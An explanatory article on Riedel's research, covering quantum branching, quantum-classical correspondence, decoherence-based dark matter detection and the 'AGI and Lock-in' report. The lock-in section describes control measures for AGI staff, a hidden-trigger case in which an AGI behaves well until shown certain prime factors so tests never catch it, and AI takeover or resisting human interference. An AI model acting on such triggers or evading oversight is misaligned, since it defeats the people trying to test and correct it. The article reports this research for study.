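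In a 2025 commentary on Taylor and McCulloch's paper, Riedel finds their criterion better motivated physically. Unlike his own 2017 result, it ties branching to irreversibility. But one state can have several conflicting sets of "good" branches, which he calls disconcerting. The proposal also works only on a fixed grid and has no version compatible with relativity.

Weingarten's proposal gives a single exact answer and is a serious attempt to account for relativity. Riedel worries that minimising a quantity forces a sharp answer where real decoherence is gradual. The constant *b* also introduces a length beyond which correlations within a branch probably can't extend, which may conflict with interferometers that keep particles in superposition over long distances. Nobody has clearly shown that either proposal recovers the familiar classical behaviour of quantities like density. Riedel asks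 whether both are "heading in the wrong direction altogether".

### Simulating one branch at a time

A good definition of branches might also be useful in simulation. Simulating *n* qubits exactly generally requires 2*ⁿ* numbers, which becomes impossible at around 50 qubits. Matrix product states and similar methods compress the description, but they work only when entanglement is limited, and each new branching adds entanglement between distant regions.

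Riedel proposes simulating a random sample of branches, picked according to their probabilities, and dropping the rest. Suppose a physicist wants the average of a product of measurements at four sites. If at least five separate regions record which branch is which, the measurements leave at least one record untouched. That record prevents interference between the branches, so the physicist can calculate the average for each branch separately and then average the results. The number of branches may grow exponentially, but the sample needed for a given accuracy doesn't have to, just as a poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country.

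The saving requires that each branch have limited entanglement and that a computer be able to find the branches efficiently. Nobody has established either condition for general systems. Complexity is generally infeasible to calculate, so neither complexity-based definition would be usable directly, though Riedel thinks approximate methods based on them could still work.

### A system that acts as its own environment

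The newest work on branches drops the external environment. In *Emergent classicality and wavefunction branching in an isolated quantum many-body system* (2026), Pilatowsky-Cameo, Cotler, Riedel and colleagues studied a collection of isolated qubits. Their large-scale variable was the total spin, which moved chaotically under regular kicks. At the start, all but four qubits pointed the same way, and the other four formed two pairs whose spins cancelled.

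Weak random interactions then spread the cancelling pairs through the whole collection, in a pattern that depends on the path the total spin has taken. This pattern acts as a hidden record because measurements of the total spin can't reveal it. With 200 qubits and no random interactions, the quantum description of the total spin soon included negative "probabilities", a sign of non-classical behaviour. A little randomness removed them, and the motion matched the classical prediction. In a simulation of 100 qubits, the team followed the branches through five steps and found that histories further apart had more distinct records.

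This doesn't settle the dispute over definitions. The model has no environment, but it still depends on a human choice of variable, because its equations are written in terms of the total spin. Every qubit also interacts with every other, so the model has no distances and Riedel's 2017 test, which needs a length, doesn't apply. According to the supplement, its conditions "fall short of a general definition". The model is more useful as a test case, because physicists now know what the branches of this system should look like and can check whether a proposed definition identifies them.

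### How much noise makes motion classical

The 2026 model draws on a series of results about noise that Riedel proved with Felipe Hernández and Daniel Ranard. Quantum and classical predictions for a small, compact wave packet agree at first. In a chaotic system, however, the packet stretches exponentially until it covers a large part of the available space, and the two predictions can then differ. This happens at around the Ehrenfest time,

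*t*ᴇ ≈ (1/λ) ln(*S*/ħ)

where λ is the rate at which small differences grow, ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and *S* is the typical action of the motion, which has the same units as ħ. Because of the logarithm, this time is short even for large objects. If *S* is 1 joule-second and small differences grow by a factor of 2.7 every second, it is only about 78 seconds. Yet large chaotic objects keep behaving classically for far longer.

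The usual explanation is that the environment destroys the superpositions. The environment also jostles the object, and too much jostling would disrupt its classical motion. The diffusion strength, *D*, measures both effects. A superposition of positions a distance ℓ apart decoheres in about ħ²/(*D*ℓ²), so only superpositions spanning less than roughly ħ/√*D* survive for long. Hernández, Ranard and Riedel asked how large *D* must be for the quantum and classical predictions to keep agreeing.

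In two papers first posted in 2023, they proved that quantum and classical predictions agree for exponentially longer than the Ehrenfest time if the noise strength *D* is much greater than ħ^(4/3), in units where the typical scales of the motion equal 1. This much noise vanishes as ħ goes to zero, so ordinary noiseless mechanics returns in that limit.

The odd exponent comes from a short calculation. The noise lets them treat the state as a mixture of wave packets no wider than ħ/√*D*. Quantum and classical mechanics agree exactly if the energy depends on position and momentum through terms no higher than squares, so the error comes from cubic terms, which grow as the cube of the packet's width. Dividing by ħ, as the quantum equation of motion does, gives an error rate of

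(1/ħ) × (ħ/√*D*)³ = ħ²/*D*^(3/2)

which is small only if *D* is much larger than ħ^(4/3).

Other physicists had argued that *D* much greater than ħ² would always do, because that already rules out large superpositions. If ħ is 10⁻³⁰ in these units, the two thresholds are 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻⁶⁰. Hernández, Ranard and Riedel (2025), in *The threshold for quantum-classical correspondence is D ∼ ℏ^(4/3)*, refuted the weaker condition with a counterexample:

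1. Stretch a wave packet in position, to a width of about ħ^(1/3). This is far too small to count as a large superposition.
2. Apply a force that depends on the square of position. It bends the packet into a banana shape in a plot of position against momentum, and the two ends of the banana interfere.
3. Stretch the packet in momentum, which magnifies the interference pattern to everyday size.

The quantum and classical predictions now differ by about 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, for one smooth, large-scale measurement of momentum, and this gap doesn't shrink as ħ does. The table summarizes the results.

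| Noise | Longest lasting superpositions | Behaviour after the Ehrenfest time |
|---|---|---|
| *D* ≪ ħ² | As large as the motion itself | Almost as if the system were isolated |
| ħ² ≪ *D* ≪ ħ^(4/3) | Between ħ^(1/3) and the size of the motion | Small-scale interference can sometimes become visible |
| *D* ≫ ħ^(4/3) | Shorter than ħ^(1/3) | Matches classical motion with a little noise |

The counterexample shows only that the stronger condition is sometimes necessary. It requires a packet that starts exactly at an unstable point and forces that reverse the direction of stretching partway through. Hernández and colleagues suspect that ordinary chaotic systems can behave the same way, but that ħ² may be enough for a class of systems in which the stretching directions never change.

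### Detecting dark matter by decoherence

Riedel has also proposed using decoherence as a signal to detect particles too light and slow to push a detector noticeably. He made the proposal while at IBM, in *Detecting Classically Undetectable Particles through Quantum Decoherence* (2012). His main target became dark matter, the unseen material that makes up about 80% of the matter in the universe. *Direct detection of classically undetectable dark matter through quantum decoherence* (2013) concentrates on particles with masses below 1 MeV, about twice the mass of an electron. At the typical speed of dark matter in our galaxy, 230 kilometres per second, such a particle carries less than one electronvolt of kinetic energy, while conventional detectors look for collisions that deposit thousands of electronvolts.

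Even a collision this gentle can ruin a superposition. Suppose a gold sphere 5 nanometres across is in a superposition of two places 100 nanometres apart. A kick of momentum *q* changes the phase between the two parts by *q*Δ*x*/ħ, where Δ*x* is their separation, so a kick of only about 6 eV/*c* shifts the phase by half a cycle. This turns "left plus right" into "left minus right" and swaps the bright and dark bands of the interference pattern. The same kick gives the sphere about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ electronvolts of energy, roughly a trillionth of the typical thermal energy at room temperature. Many random kicks blur the bands until they disappear. Equivalently, each departing particle carries a record of where the sphere was.

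Riedel's *Decoherence from classically undetectable sources* (2015) made the advantage precise. An object in a wide superposition is more sensitive to tiny kicks than the same object in any compact state, even at absolute zero. The separation has to be large compared with the object, though. In *Decoherence as a way to measure extremely soft collisions with dark matter* (2016), Riedel and Yavin point out that a micrometre-wide vibrating device in a superposition of positions only femtometres apart is a poor detector, because its two versions almost completely overlap and a particle that bounces off the shared region carries away no information about which is which.

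The original proposal would work only if dark matter collided with ordinary matter very often, and other experiments seemed to have ruled out even far lower rates. Riedel and Itay Yavin avoided this conflict by supposing a new force with a range of roughly 0.1 nanometres to 1 micrometre. Such a force would cause many very soft collisions, which other detectors miss, and few hard ones.

But a force of this kind would also act between ordinary atoms, where experiments limit its strength tightly, and between dark matter particles, where observations of colliding galaxy clusters also limit it tightly. To fit these limits, Riedel and Yavin had to assume that only a fraction of dark matter responds to the force, and that this fraction responds far more strongly than ordinary matter does. They admit that their models "are not motivated by any deep principle". The method could therefore miss dark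 matter even if the equipment worked perfectly.

They acknowledged that the signals would be extremely weak and that stray gas, heat and vibration also cause decoherence. They proposed looking for a small variation that repeats every sidereal day, the 23 hours and 56 minutes the Earth takes to turn once relative to the stars. Dark matter should arrive mostly from one direction in the galaxy, whereas most disturbances on Earth follow the 24-hour solar day. For OTIMA, an interferometer then under development in Vienna, they estimated that researchers would need to detect sidereal variations smaller than 1% of the background decoherence, using gold particles of about 5 nanometres. Even then, OTIMA could detect only dark matter that slows down inside the Earth and builds up there. More ambitious experiments, such as the proposed MAQRO space mission, would test many more possibilities.

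Riedel and Yavin expected the experiments to need "quite a few more years". Other theorists have continued the work. *Matter–Wave Interferometers as Open–System Dark Matter Detectors* (Badurina and Zurek, 2026) analyses two signals, decoherence and a steady shift in the interference pattern, within a single theory.

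## Longtermist research and the AGI lock-in report

In 2020, his first full year at NTT Research, Riedel also co-wrote a forecast of progress in quantum computing and a database of research on AI safety. The lock-in report followed in 2022. It grew partly out of work he had done for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder in the effective altruism movement.

### Forecasting from trends

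For *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2020), Riedel and Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded the research group Epoch AI, collected figures on the size and error rates of existing quantum computers. Even assuming that both would keep improving exponentially, they gave less than a 5% chance that a superconducting machine would demonstrate fault-tolerant computation before 2026, meaning that it would correct its own errors as it ran. They also gave less than a 5% chance that any machine able to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, would exist before 2039.

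The first forecast is hard to score because it depends on how much computing a proof of concept has to do. In late 2024, Google's Willow chip stored an error-corrected qubit for longer than its best physical qubit lasted, and in 2025 Google researchers performed simple operations on such qubits. On the second forecast, Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that breaking RSA-2048 would take fewer than a million physical qubits, down from an estimate of 20 million in 2019. The reduction came from better algorithms and error correction, which hardware trends don't capture.

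In an early 2023 comment on the EA Forum, Riedel objected to forecasting AI progress from a single trend. He was replying to a post that presented computing power as the main driver. He wrote that people tried to fly for centuries and succeeded soon after engines became powerful enough, but that the Wright brothers beat rivals who had put engine power ahead of flight theory. Algorithms and computing power have improved at similar rates, which the post attributed to computing power driving algorithms. Riedel suggested that a third factor, such as how fast researchers communicate or the economy grows, could be setting the pace of both. Which explanation is right will matter most once AI systems help to improve themselves, because they could do so through better code, better chips or a richer economy.

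### A database for donors

Riedel and Angelica Deibel compiled the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) to help donors who want to fund AI safety see what each organisation has produced. They hoped it would also serve as a base for reviews of the field. Its core is about 360 papers, books and reports that 17 organisations with a safety focus produced from 2016 to 2020. Another 570 or so items, including older papers and blog posts, have patchier coverage.

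Riedel and Deibel left out any paper that someone would probably have written even if nobody worried about transformative AI. This is hard to judge, and a commenter on the EA Forum disputed their selection, saying the list favoured large organisations. Riedel replied that it favoured safety organisations, including small ones, but agreed that it was unfair to researchers outside them. He added several papers the commenter suggested, but predicted that the next review would drop them as too concerned with near-term problems.

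The database shows a fall in technical safety research from 2019 to 2020, but the fall depends on what one counts:

| Technical safety research | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from safety organisations | 73 | 50 |
| Papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 |
| Including blog posts and other web content | 125 | 161 |

Riedel and Deibel considered whether the pandemic, delays in finding recent papers, or a move towards blog posts could explain the drop. None of these explained why research on "meta" safety, such as forecasting and governance, had not fallen too. Most of the drop was in conference papers, yet the number of those on meta safety rose. Without a convincing explanation, they cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data and decided not to track how individual organisations' output had changed. They also warned that citations mostly measure how much people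 discuss a paper, which is a poor guide to its importance. A donor could therefore use the database to find research, but not to rank the organisations that produced it.

### From informal notes to a report

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of essays that AI could make this the most important century in history. As part of this argument, he claimed that AI could lead to societies that stay the same for billions of years. He conceded in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) that this claim was one of the two weakest parts of the series. He had no in-depth technical report to support it, only informal notes that Riedel had made while working at Open Philanthropy.

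Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* are dated 25 July 2021, when he had been at NTT Research for almost two years. It is unclear when he worked for Open Philanthropy, because his homepage doesn't list it among his former institutions and the lock-in report mentions the job without giving dates.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) supplied the technical report that Karnofsky had lacked. Finnveden was the lead author and did most of the work at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024. Some parts began as an unfinished report that Riedel had prepared at Open Philanthropy, probably the notes Karnofsky had cited or a version of them. Shulman contributed many of the ideas, and he and Riedel both commented on several drafts. The use of digital error correction is the part of the argument that can most safely be traced to Riedel, because Karnofsky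 had already cited his notes for it.

### What they mean by lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues argue that much about the long-run future is open now, but that AGI would make it possible to settle important parts of it, in many different ways, for millions or even trillions of years. Their view lies between those of people who think the future will never be predictable and people who think it is already settled, because humanity will soon die out, evolution will favour whoever reproduces fastest, or moral reflection will lead everyone to the same goal.

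Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is much less uncertain than before. The philosopher Toby Ord had defined it as key aspects of the future becoming almost impossible to change. They avoid Ord's definition because it depends on who counts as able to make the change. A society run by AIs that dislike change might be able to change but never do it. They admit that their own definition treats a ruler who rashly fixes today's best guess in place the same as a society that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

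"AGI and Lock-in" does not assume that lock-in would be bad. Locking in the wrong values could be an existential catastrophe, but people might want to permanently protect basic human rights or ban weapons that could destroy civilisation.

### Storing values for a billion years

Writing preserves too little of what people value. The people who wrote the Bible still influence the world, but nobody can ask them about a dilemma that a new technology creates. With AGI, an institution could store whole minds, either emulations of human brains or AGIs that had spent a long time learning what the founders wanted. When a hard case arose, the institution could start up a stored mind and ask it what to do.

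Stored data decays, so the institution would also need error correction. In the simplest version, it keeps several copies of each bit and uses the majority value. (Copies also matter in Riedel's physics, where they let observers agree.) Computation is harder to protect because one early error can spoil everything that follows, so the machine performs each step several times on separate hardware and passes on the most common answer. To keep the overall chance of error constant, a computation of *w* operations needs about *w* log *w* operations in total. Going from 10¹² operations to 10²⁴ doubles the logarithm, so each operation needs only about twice as much redundancy.

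In the EA Forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage a petabyte of data (10¹⁵ bytes) would need to keep the chance of an error below 1% over a billion years. Finnveden took an error rate for ordinary computer memory, 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, and assumed that the computer resets every bit once a day to the value held by most of its copies.

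| Copies of each bit | After a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | A given bit has a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | About 2 million errors in the petabyte |
| 5 | A 99.99% chance of no errors at all |

Accidents such as earthquakes can destroy a whole site, so Finnveden also assumed the data would be stored at five sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of being lost on any day, and the institution replaces any lost site within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that at least one site is always working. Five copies at each of the five sites would take up 25 petabytes. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that somebody keeps supplying electricity and replacing worn-out hardware.

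Trammell then asked whether a civilisation that used 96% of its storage for backups would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would need that much backup. Trammell also suggested that even a civilisation without rivals might accept some risk to its values in return for ten times the usable storage. Finnveden expected most civilisations to be rich enough not to need the trade, but granted that a civilisation that cared less about the distant future might make it.

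### Keeping AI staff loyal

An institution also needs staff who act on its values. Human officials have their own aims, so Finnveden and colleagues imagine AGIs doing every essential job. This requires solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.

Riedel and his coauthors think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the alignment problem. Human-level AGI would be enough, and a dominant institution could ban rival systems, so it could use systems that are slow and expensive to check. They think this version can probably be solved with enough time. If people deploy AGI widely without solving alignment, they expect misaligned AI systems to take over.

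Drift in values is the weakest step. Error correction protects a file from damage, but it can't stop an AGI from changing its goals after correctly processing something new. If an AGI's goals are mixed up with everything else it knows, as they seem to be in humans, learning about the world could shift them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

- For important decisions, start several fresh copies of the original mind, give each a different summary of the evidence, and compare their answers.
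- Reset AGIs that do routine work to a well-tested state as often as the job allows.
- Have copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more, and block anything that looks catastrophic.
- Test AGIs in simulated crises, and examine their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

Tests can miss some bad behaviour. For example, an AGI could behave well until someone shows it the two prime factors of a particular enormous number. It could check the factors with a single multiplication, but its testers might be unable to find them, so no test would trigger the bad behaviour. Finnveden and colleagues suggest extra supervision whenever such an input appears, and tools for reading an AGI's intentions directly. They think it is more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AGIs transparent enough for such tools to work.

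If an argument still caused trouble, the institution could stop its AGIs from considering it. It could also halt philosophy, or even all technological progress, though stopping technology too early would leave it unable to escape Earth when the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. Finnveden and colleagues don't recommend any of this. They note that resetting minds would be a serious wrong if AI systems have moral standing, but an unscrupulous founder might do it anyway.

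### Outlasting disasters and rivals

Past attempts at permanent rule failed quickly. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and invaders destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century. Technology might end ageing, which is one cause of change but may not be the main one. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, calculated that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing, so loyal staff matter more for keeping power than long life does.

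The last step of the argument therefore assumes that an institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. With AGIs in every essential job, it could survive a strike or a mutiny by its human subjects. Asteroids and supervolcanoes mainly threaten civilisation by filling the sky with dust, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared. After about a billion years, the institution would have to move to other solar systems and take its error-corrected values with it.

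Some events would destroy even backups spread across many solar systems. Finnveden and colleagues mention the Big Rip, a hypothetical future in which the expansion of the universe tears everything apart. Vacuum decay is another such event. If empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, a bubble of lower-energy space could form and spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. In 2025, Riedel published an expert survey with J. Stone, Y. Saleh and D. Wright on the probability that space is not in its lowest energy state, and on whether technology could trigger the decay. If it could, a dominant institution would have to prevent anyone from trying.

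Watching for human rebels might be expensive. As an extreme case, Finnveden and colleagues imagine one AGI guarding each person. They estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour in 2022. For everyone on Earth, that is about $700 trillion a year, some seven times the world's economic output at the time. Computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, which would reduce the total to between $2 trillion and $120 trillion after ten years. The plan is affordable only if prices keep falling quickly or AGI makes the world much richer. Finnveden and colleagues expect both, and also doubt that anyone would need to watch the whole population. It might be enough to control powerful weapons and unauthorised space travel. Their main worry is cybersecurity, because a single hack might do more damage in a world with centralised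 power.

### Feasible or likely?

Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue that lock-in is feasible, and say little about whether it will happen. They regard the arguments about storage and about outlasting disasters and rivals as solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but can't "knowably identify and exclude all possible sources of drift". They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

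Riedel and his co-authors are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating. They also think that, leaving aside encounters with aliens, a society stable for trillions of years is more likely than not to be possible, and that the arguments support a probability of at least 20%. That figure is only the probability that such a society could exist, so the chance that anyone will build one could be far lower.

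Finnveden and colleagues' main argument about the likelihood of lock-in is that it has many chances to happen. If a society has a 0.1% chance of entering a permanent state each year, its chance of avoiding one for 10,000 years is less than 1 in 20,000. But the yearly chance could change, and a society could work to reduce it. They reply that a society that had made lock-in permanently unlikely would already have stabilised at least one of its features.

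Riedel and his coauthors think that getting powerful groups to agree is a bigger obstacle to lock-in than cost. AGI might help with that too, because rivals could jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise. Leaders might also want stability for selfish reasons, since a ruler could face centuries' worth of turmoil in one lifetime if AGI speeds up technological change and political upheaval.

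### Objections and later use

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI and philosophy, raised the most serious objection in the EA Forum discussion. Suppose a civilisation has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AIs finds an argument that a new method would be twice as efficient. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's AIs share a flaw in reasoning that leads them to accept it. They switch to the new method and fill space with something that has no value by their own standards. A majority vote wouldn't catch the mistake, because every voter has the same flaw.

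Finnveden broadly agreed that this was an open question for any civilisation that kept thinking about its values. He said that a civilisation that cared only about stability could be "unreasonably conservative" and let no AI do anything like philosophy, though he added that this seemed like a bad idea. Dai doubted that philosophy could be stopped separately from technology, because new technologies often raise philosophical questions about how to use them safely. Nobody in the thread replied to this objection, which weakens one of the report's last defences against drift.

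Riedel asked Dai whether the objection was really about the desirability of lock-in, since the report mostly argued only that it was feasible. Dai replied that calling lock-in feasible means little without saying how much value it would sacrifice. If the only workable method throws away 99% of the universe's potential value, that loss matters more than the method's feasibility. Dai then softened the criticism, because it might not be obvious to others that lock-in is feasible even at such a loss. For anyone worried about a tyrant who would gladly accept that loss, Riedel's narrower question of feasibility is the relevant one.

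The philosopher Michael Plant saw a conflict between lock-in, which needs aligned AGI, and the usual warning from pessimists that we will fail to align it. Finnveden answered that most pessimists doubt that we will solve alignment in time, not that it can be solved. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, who thinks that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

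Jim Buhler, another commenter, asked why anyone would need a stable institution if an AGI kept its goals separate from everything else it learned. Finnveden agreed that the safeguards against drift would then be mostly unnecessary, because the AGI could store its goals in a well-protected file. He had mainly been imagining AGIs whose goals are harder to separate.

Competition between societies could also prevent lock-in. Robin Hanson, Riedel's co-author on the aestivation paper, had made this argument against Karnofsky on his blog, Overcoming Bias. As Karnofsky describes it, Hanson expects populations to grow until nearly everyone has to work constantly to survive. Karnofsky replied that the first country to develop advanced AI might gain an overwhelming lead, that great powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or that settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. In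 the same thread on *AGI and Lock-In*, one of the report's authors conceded that competition could prevent lock-in in practice, but thought there was a real chance that rivals would agree on a lasting compromise or each become stable separately. The author admitted that this view was hard to argue for and rested largely on not having heard a good case for any particular alternative.

William MacAskill drew on the report's central argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) to argue that AGI could enforce an institution's rules for a very long time. The research organisation Forethought published his essay and also hosts the report. Other researchers have taken up a case that Finnveden and colleagues left aside, in which an AGI pursues a goal of its own and prevents humans from interfering. The field still lacks a settled definition of lock-in. *What is lock-in*, an online post that tries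 to define the term more firmly, lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom first among key thinkers. Bostrom introduced the idea of a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level.
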